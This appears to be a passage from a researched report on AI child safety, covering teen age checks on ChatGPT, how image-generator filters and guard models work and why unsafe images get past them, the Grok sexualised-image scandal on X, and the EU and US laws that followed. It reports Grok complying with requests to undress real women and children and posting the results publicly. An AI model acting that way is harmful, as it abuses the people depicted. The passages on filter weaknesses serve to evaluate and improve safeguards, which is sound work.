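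Adults' access is the other main concern. Some adults have no identity document or don't want to photograph their face, and NIST's results show that a face check would stop most 18-year-olds. For now, an adult who fails loses fairly little, because the teenage version of ChatGPT still answers ordinary questions. The harm would be much greater if failing meant losing the service.

Child-safety advocates reply that the current arrangement puts most of the risk on children. Fowler argues that a week is too long to leave a child in the adult version, and that OpenAI must either identify teenagers much faster or demand stronger proof of age before it lets anyone in. His organisation, the Youth AI Safety Institute, wants OpenAI to keep under-18s off ChatGPT until it can show that the protections work, and fears that the marketing gives parents false confidence. *Child safety experts are skeptical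 of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports a similar view from other specialists, who say the company must first prove that it can be trusted. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses funding from industry, including from companies whose products the institute tests. This is a possible conflict of interest, but it would not obviously make the institute hostile to OpenAI.

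The advocates are right that alerts can give parents false confidence, since a parent who expects an alert may watch less closely. But their proposed ban would depend on the same age checks that failed in the institute's tests, and a 14-year-old who got past them would be using the version with the fewest protections. Making the checks strong enough would mean asking hundreds of millions of adults for a selfie or an identity document.

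OpenAI could instead give everyone the stricter settings until they prove they are adults. Only people who wanted the adult version would then have to give up any privacy, and children the model failed to identify would also get the stricter settings. Parental alerts would still reach only families who had linked their accounts.

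## Filters on image generators and why unsafe images get through

Operators of image generators have to judge the request and the picture, whoever the user is. They can't rely on age assurance, because an adult has no more right than a teenager to make a sexualised picture of a classmate.

### How Stable Diffusion's safety checker works

In 2022 the AI company Hugging Face distributed the image generator Stable Diffusion with an output filter called the safety checker. Newer filters work better, but this one is simple and its code is public.

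To check a finished picture, the software first uses CLIP, a neural network trained on captioned pictures, to turn it into an embedding, which is a list of hundreds of numbers. Pictures and words with similar meanings get similar lists, so a photograph of a dog ends up close to the word "dog". The checker holds 17 stored lists, one for each banned concept, and compares the picture's list with each of them using cosine similarity:

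cosine similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

A is the picture's list and B is a stored one. To get A · B, the software multiplies each number in A by the number in the same position in B and adds up the results. |A| is the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Each concept has its own threshold, and if the picture's similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black square instead of the picture.

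In an invented example with only three numbers per list, the banned concept is (1, 2, 2) and a new picture is (2, 1, 2). The products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and each list has a vector length of 3, so the similarity is 8 ÷ (3 × 3), or 0.89. A second picture, (2, 2, −1), scores 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44. With a threshold of 0.65, the checker would block the first picture and show the second.

The code from Hugging Face also contains three "special care" concepts. A match with one of these doesn't block the picture, but it makes the checker slightly stricter about the other 17. *DiffGuard* (2024) points out that the developers published all these concepts only as lists of numbers and never said what they stood for. This makes mistakes hard to explain. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022) describes how the checker blocked her harmless picture of dolphins. She could only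 guess that it had come too close to one of the concepts, which she describes as sexual.

### Where to set the threshold

According to a comment in the code, strengthening the filter will also block more harmless pictures. Suppose five unsafe pictures score 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.66 and 0.58, and five harmless ones score 0.71, 0.62, 0.49, 0.35 and 0.20.

| Threshold | Unsafe pictures missed | Harmless pictures blocked |
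|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.65 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.55 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

No threshold sorts all ten pictures correctly, because one harmless picture scores higher than two of the unsafe ones. The operator can adjust the threshold to block fewer harmless pictures or to let fewer unsafe ones through, but only a better filter would reduce both errors.

Companies face the same choice with commercial systems. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator it added to ChatGPT that March. OpenAI tested the generator on difficult conversations written by outside testers. With filters on prompts and outputs, 4.5% of results were unsafe, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could refuse requests too, unsafe results fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. Ordinary users would probably see fewer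 of both, because their requests are rarely this difficult.

### Guard models and commercial services

Many newer image filters are guard models that can process text and pictures together. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes several, including Meta's Llama Guard 4, which classifies written prompts with or without an accompanying picture, and GuardReasoner-VL, which reasons about a case before labelling it. Instead of running its own filter, an operator can send pictures to a commercial service. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested four widely used services, from OpenAI, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

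Independent comparisons of filters are scarce. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares three because its study of image generators needed a filter, which gave little reason to favour any supplier. Two people labelled 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements. Stable Diffusion's checker matched their labels on 59.0% of the pictures, an academic classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and a service the paper calls the Moderation API, presumably OpenAI's, on 89.2%. Even the best filter therefore got about 43 pictures wrong. The figures don't separate missed unsafe pictures from blocked harmless ones, a distinction an operator would need before choosing a filter.

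Filters also disagree with one another. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on the same two sets of pictures. One set was the 7.9 million pictures they had collected to train an image generator. The other was 10,000 generated pictures, mostly made from prompts intended to produce unsafe content.

| Filter | Training pictures flagged | Generated pictures flagged |
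|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.2% | 16.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 2.4% | 9.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.8% | 9.2% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged about ten times as many training images as LlavaGuard but far fewer of the generated ones. Neither filter is consistently stricter, so an operator couldn't make them agree by adjusting a threshold. They follow different policies and probably respond differently to different kinds of image. The reported percentage of unsafe images from a generator therefore depends heavily on which filter is used.

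Giving a guard model the operator's own written rules may not fix this. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tested current models on pairs of closely matched pictures, one safe and one unsafe, and found that they stick too closely to the policy they learned in training and fail to adapt to a new one. A service that operates under several countries' laws may therefore need to retrain its filter or use more than one.

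Filters trained on photographs may also do worse on AI-generated pictures. *UnsafeBench* (2024), which compared real and AI-generated pictures in a human-labeled set of 10,000, found that the generated ones tended to be noisier and more complex. Generators have improved a great deal since 2024, so these differences may have changed, but an operator should still test its filter on pictures from its own model.

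### Removing unsafe pictures from the training data

Developers can also try to keep a generator from making unsafe pictures by removing such pictures from its training data. To test how much this helps, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same generator many times, changing only the number of training pictures and the share that LlavaGuard had labelled unsafe. Each model made 10,000 pictures. Nine in ten prompts were adversarial (intended to produce unsafe content), and the rest were harmless.

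About 1.2% of the original training pictures were unsafe. A model trained on the full set made unsafe pictures 20.6% of the time. Removing the unsafe pictures from the set reduced the rate to 16.6%, while raising their share to 5% increased it to 25.5%, and to 9.6% increased it to 26.4%. The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to a rate of 20.6% when mixed into about eight million pictures, but 26.2% when mixed into one million.

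The harmless prompts led to unsafe pictures only about 1% of the time, however many unsafe pictures were in the training data. Cleaning the data therefore helps mainly when someone asks for something unsafe. It is still worth doing because it had no measurable effect on picture quality.

The researchers then applied a much stricter standard, keeping only pictures that all four filters classified as safe. This removed another 14.7% of the training data, but the new model still made unsafe pictures 13.6% of the time. That rate is for mostly adversarial prompts and uses LlavaGuard's definition of unsafe, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see such a picture. Repeated runs with the less strictly filtered data gave rates between 11.4% and 20.1%, so the improvement from 16.6% to 13.6% may be partly chance, but all of these rates are far above zero.

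The most likely explanation is that a generator can combine safe things into an unsafe picture. A model that has learned what knives, people and wounds look like in innocent settings may be able to combine them in a violent one. Friedrich and colleagues arrived at this explanation largely by ruling out others. For example, only 1.0% of the pictures that LlavaGuard had passed were flagged by at least two of the three other filters, which is too few to account for the results. eSafety assumes the same ability when it warns that a model could produce CSAM after learning from adult pornography and innocent pictures of children. Friedrich and colleagues couldn't legally test whether a model can do this.

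Replacing the text encoder helped more. When the researchers switched to SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to disregard unsafe meanings, the rate with filtered data fell from 16.6% to 9.6%. A developer has to choose the encoder early, because the rest of the model learns to work with it.

Later training can undo the benefit of filtering the training data. The researchers fine-tuned the models on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all of which the four filters classified as safe. The rate for the model trained on filtered data rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, higher than the unfiltered model's rate before fine-tuning. Companies routinely fine-tune generators to make their pictures look better, so they should repeat their safety tests afterwards.

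Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, but the results reflect poorly on the industry. The study also tested 17 downloadable generators released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the rate of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year. The rate for nudity stayed roughly level, while the rate for self-harm rose steeply. Developers may be filtering nudity more carefully than other subjects, though newer models are also better at drawing whatever a prompt describes.

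### Checking and rewriting the prompt

Filtering prompts can stop an unsafe picture from being made. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a prompt filter that uses the image generator's own text encoder. The encoder adds a marker to the end of each prompt, and the numbers for that marker summarise the whole prompt. A small neural network converts those numbers into a safety score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged.

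SafeGuider edits the remaining prompts rather than refusing them. It tries leaving out different words, looks for a version that scores as safe while staying close to the original meaning, and generates an image from that version. Someone who worded an innocent request carelessly would still get a usable image.

Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider themselves on several collections of prompts meant to produce unsafe pictures, and at most 5.48% of the prompts in any collection got past the filter. It wrongly flagged 0.70% of the harmless prompts in one set and 0.15% in another, while GuardT2I, an earlier prompt filter, blocked 73% and 48% of the same prompts. With SafeGuider, pictures from harmless prompts matched their descriptions almost exactly as well as without it.

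SafeGuider's even larger lead over commercial text filters is misleading. One of the collections, I2P, consists of prompts that real users wrote. According to Qi and colleagues, OpenAI's filter let through 91% of I2P's sexual prompts, Amazon's 85% and Microsoft's 82%. The researchers counted each of these as a failure, whether or not the prompt would have produced an unsafe picture. In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that only 23% of the pictures that an unprotected version of Stable Diffusion made from these prompts were unsafe. The commercial filters were probably right to let many of the prompts through, and SafeGuider must have flagged many that would have produced harmless pictures.

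SafeGuider's low false-alarm rate comes from tests on everyday picture captions, which are easy to recognise as harmless. Verily's test of its crisis filter had the same weakness. Prompts for medical illustrations, classical nudes or war photography would be a harder test.

Rewriting a prompt is also less reliable than refusing it. Across the collections, an automated detector found 82% to 93% less nudity in pictures made with SafeGuider than in those from the unprotected model. The remaining nudity might be acceptable if the prompt was a careless request about an imaginary person, but the operator should refuse a request for a sexualised picture of a classmate.

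### Correcting the picture as it forms

A diffusion model generates an image in steps, so software can also intervene partway through. One approach, called steering, pushes the model's internal calculations away from unsafe content. Meng and colleagues argue that this often damages harmless pictures, because a model's representation of an unsafe idea overlaps with its representations of harmless ones. They call this loss of quality a "safety tax".

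To avoid that tax, they built SafePatch, a separate module that leaves the generator itself unchanged. At each step, the generator predicts the noise to remove, and SafePatch adds a correction:

final prediction = generator's prediction + SafePatch's correction

SafePatch starts as a copy of part of the generator, so it represents pictures the same way. The researchers trained it on unsafe prompts, each paired with a safe picture that kept everything else in the request, such as the setting and the style. They also trained it on ordinary captions and pictures so it would learn to add almost nothing when a request is harmless.

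The table shows the share of pictures that automated classifiers flagged as unsafe when Meng and colleagues ran the I2P prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. SafeGen is an earlier method that alters the generator itself.

| Defence | Sexual | Self-harm | Violence | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 27% | 32% | 27% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 8% | 24% | 28% | 21% |
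| SafeGen | 7% | 10% | 13% | 11% |
| SafePatch | 5% | 8% | 8% | 7% |

SafePatch did best, with no measurable loss of image quality. On a standard measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better, the generator scored 24.90 with SafePatch and 25.22 without it. SafeGen scored 29.96.

SafePatch also held up fairly well against two sets of prompts that other researchers had designed to defeat safeguards. On one set, it reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 55% to 9%. On the other, it reduced nudity from 81% to 6% and violence from 96% to 24%. An operator still couldn't rely on SafePatch alone if about a quarter of such prompts produced violent pictures.

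SafePatch's own developers, at Shandong University and Netflix's Eyeline Studios, produced these results using two imperfect classifiers. One of them, NudeNet, had also helped to select the safe pictures for training, so SafePatch may have learned partly to make pictures that NudeNet rates as safe. The other classifier seems to flag safe pictures as unsafe in some cases. When the researchers looked at the 9% themselves, they found no unsafe pictures. SafePatch also needs extra computing power for every picture, and a developer has to train a new version for each generator.

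Defences designed for older generators don't always work on newer ones. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, tested several on FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, whose internal design differs from the 2022 model's. One steering method, SAFREE, raised the share of unsafe pictures from 24.7% to 30.1% on FLUX.1 Dev but lowered it on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

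The researchers' own method, SafeDIG, compares the generator's internal activity on matched safe and harmful prompts, estimates where a correction will be most reliable, and applies it there. In their tests, it reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 24.7% to 11.5% on FLUX.1 Dev and from 45.7% to 25.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. When they made ten pictures from each prompt, 38% of the prompts still produced at least one unsafe picture on FLUX.1 Dev with SafeDIG. A service that offers users several pictures at a time therefore needs a much lower failure rate per picture.

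*InGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, combines checks at several points inside the generator. It sorts prompts into benign, risky and unsafe, blocks the unsafe ones and adjusts the risky ones. It then checks the partly generated image and stops if it detects a problem. For the images it stopped, this saved 50% to 56% of the generation steps.

Alibaba's researchers report that InGuard achieved a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% on their own test prompts across five current downloadable models. This matched or beat the rate for a conventional prompt filter and output filter used together, and InGuard interfered with harmless requests much less often.

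### The layers in a commercial service

Large services combine several of these methods. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes three checks. A language model first checks whether a request breaks the rules. A second model, trained to reason about safety policies, then examines the prompt together with any uploaded picture. The same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also filters its training data.

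OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the main version of the generator, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe picture that a user would have seen. That last figure was 1.64% for the previous generator, but the difference could be due to chance.

The safeguards blocked more than 99% of the sexual prompts that didn't lead to a safe picture, but only about 78% for prompts about crime and other wrongdoing. The samples were small, though. The published percentages fit a set of 193 sexual prompts, only one of which produced an unsafe picture, so the true failure rate for sexual prompts could easily be several times higher.

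A filter with a low failure rate can still let through many unsafe pictures. People make more than 3 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's generators, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing*. If one request in a thousand were as hostile as those in the test, about 33,000 unsafe pictures would get through every week. Nobody outside the company knows the real share of hostile requests.

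OpenAI ran the test and an automated system graded it. The card gives no figure for harmless requests that the safeguards blocked, so outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards behind the low failure rate hinder ordinary users. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a newer card, for Images 2.6. There is little outside evidence, but CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* reports that researchers got violent and sexualised pictures from an earlier OpenAI system.

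### Why unsafe pictures still get through

A prompt filter and a generator can interpret the same words differently. *InGuard* explains that conventional prompt filters often use a separate, small language model because a larger one would be slow and expensive to run, while the generator has a more capable text encoder. The filter may therefore miss an unsafe meaning that the generator picks up. SafeGuider and InGuard reduce this mismatch by using the generator's own encoder, but their classifiers still have to recognise kinds of request that were missing from their training examples.

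The prompt alone doesn't determine what a picture will look like, because each picture starts from different random noise. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 of their test prompts 16 times each on a model trained with filtered data. About 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, 40% sometimes did, and 2% always did. Operators therefore need to check every picture, including those from prompts they have already approved.

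Output filters have a different weakness because they detect only the categories their developers chose. In Meng and colleagues' test, Stable Diffusion's checker reduced sexual pictures by about two-thirds but hardly affected violent ones. Commercial services can also miss harm that arises from a combination of pictures. The four that *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* tested were designed to judge one picture at a time, so the researchers had to paste several pictures into a single image to test combinations. CSAM needs separate detection tools, partly because researchers can't freely collect examples to train an ordinary filter.

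These filters protect no one if the person running the generator leaves them out. Boykis noted in 2022 that the version of Stable Diffusion people could download and run themselves had no safety filter, unlike the one in Hugging Face's toolkit. Even the toolkit didn't always include one. In *SDXL Safety Checker*, a Hugging Face forum discussion, a user learned that the standard software for a later model, SDXL, came without a filter and that he would have to add it himself.

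Friedrich and colleagues argue that cleaning the training data is more durable for downloadable models, since its effects are part of the model. They are partly right, but their own fine-tuning experiment shows that later training can easily weaken those effects, even unintentionally. Once a model can be downloaded, its developer can make misuse harder but can't prevent it. A company that runs a generator on its own servers doesn't have that excuse, because it controls every request and every picture.

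Whether a picture is harmful can also depend on facts that aren't in it. A realistic picture of a woman in a bikini might be an advertisement with an imaginary model or a nudified photograph of someone's colleague, and a filter that checks only the finished picture can't distinguish the two. OpenAI checks the uploaded photograph and the instruction together, which reveals when a user wants to undress someone in an existing photograph, but not whether that person agreed. To prevent nudification reliably, an operator would have to refuse such edits to any photograph of a person, even for users who only want to edit pictures of themselves.

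## Grok's sexualised images of real people and children

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or placing them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

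Elon Musk owns X and controls xAI, the company that makes Grok. xAI also offers Grok in an app separate from X, and this separation later limited what some regulators could investigate.

### From launch to restrictions

On 29 December X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs with a short written request, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Musk joined in at first, reposting generated pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis.

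X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026, eleven days after launch. This reduced the number of users and linked each one to a payment, but it didn't screen the pictures. On 14 January X added technical limits on edits that undress people. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* lists a ban on editing real people into revealing clothes among the January measures, along with a block on the feature where such pictures are illegal. Because the block depends on the user's location, someone in a country without such a law could still alter a photograph of a person in a country that has one.

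X said in January that it had blocked these edits, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. However, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported later that month that the separate Grok app was still producing images that undressed real people. If so, xAI had blocked the edits on X but still allowed them through the app.

X was also slow to remove pictures that Grok had posted. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children that researchers had found in a sample were still online on 15 January. That is about 29 pictures, each roughly a week old or more.

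Outsiders have struggled to check X's claims. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexualised images on the platform. He adds that the problem there extends well beyond Grok.

### How researchers counted the images

Three groups examined large samples of the pictures that Grok posted on X.

| Source | Pictures examined | Dates | Main result |
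|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, and 0.5% were sexualised images of children |

The most widely quoted estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period and sorted them with the help of AI. It counted photorealistic images as sexualised if they showed people in sexual poses or situations, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. It found 12,995 such images in the sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

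CCDH then estimated totals for X by counting each image in its sample as about 231. The 12,995 sexualised images in the sample gave an estimate of 3,002,712. The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* reports that the sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which gives an estimate of more than 23,000 on X.

The first total is given to seven digits, which is more precise than the sample supports, but the sampling error is small. With 20,000 random pictures, the 65% is accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 images in either direction. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on only 101 pictures, and sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

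Classification mistakes could also distort the count. If the software wrongly labelled one picture in a thousand as showing a sexualised child, it would add about 20 false cases to the 101, unless a person checked each one. It is hard to judge age from an altered picture of a teenager or young adult.

The figures for women are better supported because the three counts roughly agree. In AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, which works out at about 43% of all the pictures. The New York Times reached 41% by using one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, and its reporters checked a selection by eye. CCDH's estimate of almost two million images of women is a little over 40% of its total. All three counts relied on AI classification, so they could share some errors,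 but they used different samples and definitions.

Using Google's Gemini model to estimate ages, AI Forensics also found that 2% of pictures showed someone who looked 18 or younger. This isn't comparable with CCDH's figure for children, which was a quarter as high, because the 2% included 18-year-olds and wasn't limited to sexualised pictures.

CCDH's figure of 3 million counts sexualised images, not people, and Particle.news notes that CCDH didn't assess consent. Some of the images may show imaginary people or users who altered photographs of themselves, and one victim may appear in dozens. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a conservative estimate by the detection company Copyleaks of about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, while CCDH's total works out at 190 sexualised images a minute. The two figures don't contradict each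 other, because Copyleaks counted only the images that it could observe and judged nonconsensual.

An unknown share of the 23,000 images of children would meet the legal definition of CSAM. CCDH's definition of sexualised images includes swimwear, and a picture of a child in a bikini may not meet the legal definition, so the evidence doesn't support accounts that describe all 23,000 as CSAM.

But all these counts omit whatever users made privately in the separate app. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, said people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Nobody has published an estimate of how much.

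### Whether users defeated a filter

Most of the requests to Grok seem to have needed no disguise to get past a filter. People asked publicly and in plain words for a change of clothing, and Grok complied. Sexualised pictures made up half or more of everything Grok posted, which is unlikely to have happened with a working filter.

Grok probably had some filters. Indicator mentions Telegram users who exchanged tips on producing sexual images with it, which suggests that it refused at least some requests. A filter that blocked full nudity but allowed bikini edits would fit the evidence. Such a filter would have been a poor choice for a tool that edits photographs of strangers, because a bikini edit can humiliate someone without showing nudity.

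Musk defended Grok in a post on X on 14 January, saying that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that it makes pictures only when users ask, and that any unexpected result came from adversarial manipulation of its prompts. Even if true, his denial about naked images doesn't answer most of the complaints, which were about people in revealing clothes or sexual poses. Users did request each picture, but the operator could have refused the request, stopped the picture from being generated, or chosen not to post it from its own account.

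Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built". She cites a report based on internal documents that the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Chai, a much smaller service, reported 6.5 safety staff to Australia's regulator. Vergnolle also points to the "spicy" mode of xAI's video generator as a sign that the company wanted edgier material.

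Her two possibilities would have different consequences in court. Removing a working filter would suggest that xAI knew of the danger, while never building one might only show carelessness. The public evidence doesn't settle which is right, but either fits the facts better than the idea that users got around a working filter. The speed of the repair also counts against xAI, because if it could limit these edits on X within 16 days of launch, it could probably have done so before launch.

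### The investigations

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case concerns X's duties under the Online Safety Act to assess the risk of illegal content on its service, take proportionate steps to prevent people from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once aware of it. Intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are priority categories under the Act. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies or advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site.

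The investigation covers X but not xAI. When Ofcom opened it, it was still assessing a response that xAI had sent on 9 January. By February, Ofcom had concluded that the law limits its power to examine how standalone chatbots create illegal images, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026). Ofcom can therefore examine how the images spread on X, but it has much less power over the separate Grok app, which reportedly still produced images of people undressed after the January restrictions.

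On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content. It had found that some accounts could reach pornography on X without the required age check, a fault unrelated to Grok. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom stopped investigating X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without ruling on whether X had met them. The investigation still covers CSAM because it is illegal. Ofcom had not yet made any findings about Grok and promised another update before the end of 2026.

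On 26 January 2026 the European Commission announced a second case in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*. This EU law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X did so for Grok, and whether it sent the required risk report before adding functions that would greatly change those risks.

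X's risk reports may be the best evidence against it. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform as a low risk. Vergnolle concludes from the companies' legal and technical links that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess, though X could argue that it is a separate service. Her conclusion is persuasive for the version of Grok that posted on X under its own account, and weaker for the separate app. The Commission had not decided the case by early December.

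California's attorney general and the UK privacy regulator also opened inquiries, CMS reports. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* also reports a formal investigation by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Privacy regulators can examine how a company uses people's photographs whether or not the resulting images appear on a social network, so they may be able to act on the conduct that Ofcom can't.

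French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites.

Private plaintiffs have also sued xAI. Vergnolle cites a complaint alleging that the company failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails", and a September 2026 report on a lawsuit alleging that it trained its model on CSAM. The guardrail claim resembles Megan Garcia's product-defect argument against Character.AI. The training claim is far more serious, but Grok's output alone can't prove it, because a model may not need abuse images in its training data to produce CSAM.

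### What the EU ban requires

The scandal came while the EU was revising its AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's November 2025 proposal contained no ban on nudification. EU governments added one to their negotiating position in March 2026 and the European Parliament backed an equivalent ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

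Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes its wording. It covers AI systems that make or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing them in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce CSAM. A provider, the company that puts a system on the market, breaks the law in either of two situations:

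- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

The first covers dedicated nudification apps. The second covers general image generators and seems to describe Grok in January well, since thousands of users got sexualised edits with ordinary requests. Under the Act, a deployer is an organisation or person using the system, and is liable only for using it in order to make the banned material.

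The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, suggests safeguards including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. A provider needn't use all of them. Its measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The regulation sets no acceptable failure rate, and even OpenAI's layered filters let through about 1% of hostile prompts in the company's own test, so regulators will have to decide how much failure to allow. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

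The ban's biggest limitation is its definition of intimate material. The regulation excludes realistic, partly nude pictures in which no intimate parts are visible and nobody is engaged in sexually explicit activity, so it would not cover many of the bikini edits that caused the scandal. Exposed buttocks count as intimate parts, so some swimwear pictures would qualify, but no published count separates these from the rest. The narrow definition usefully keeps virtual clothes-fitting services and much ordinary photo editing legal, but xAI could comply with this part of the ban and still let users edit a photo of a colleague to show them in a bikini.

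National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the limit for large companies, but Jarovsky notes that the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000, which may not deter an anonymous owner outside Europe.

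NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day into the ban is too early to judge enforcement, but the finding shows that few of the sites withdrew voluntarily. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says the Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop such apps from spreading.

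In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue that search engines, payment companies and web hosts should have duties as well, because most sexual deepfakes are on small, often offshore sites. They searched 200 such sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members linked to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. They found live manipulated images of only eight of the 50, all women. Many of the others appeared in search results or on pages that put a politician's portrait beside a link to a nudification tool.

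### What the Take It Down Act requires

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The Act does not address the tools used to make the images.

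Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that host users' content to run a removal service. After a valid request from the person depicted, or someone acting for them, the platform has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. Shultz and colleagues note that the UK now has a 48-hour limit as well, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

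The removal duty would have helped some of Grok's victims if it had applied in January. Like the European ban, however, it doesn't cover an ordinary bikini edit, because the Act is limited to exposed intimate parts, sexual fluids and sexually explicit conduct. Some of the worst pictures might qualify, since The New York Times describes Grok images of people covered in fluids.

The Act also does not require the maker of an image generator to filter anything. xAI could respond to every valid request on time without changing the generator. The victim has to find and report each picture, and the Act requires the removal of identical copies only. A user can generate a slightly different edit of the same photograph within seconds, which the victim then has to find and report separately.

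## Detecting AI-generated child sexual abuse images

Hash matching, the main tool against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), recognises copies of a known abuse image wherever they appear, but it cannot recognise a new picture made by an image generator. The removal duty in the Take It Down Act has the same limit, because it also works on copies of a picture that someone has already found.

### How hash matching works

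An analyst confirms that a picture is illegal. Software then computes a fingerprint, or hash, from the picture, and the analyst's organisation adds the fingerprint to a list. When a user uploads a picture, the service computes its fingerprint the same way and compares it with the list. If it is close enough to an entry, the service can block the upload, and a US company must report it to NCMEC. Services share only the fingerprints, so a company can check for abuse images without holding any.

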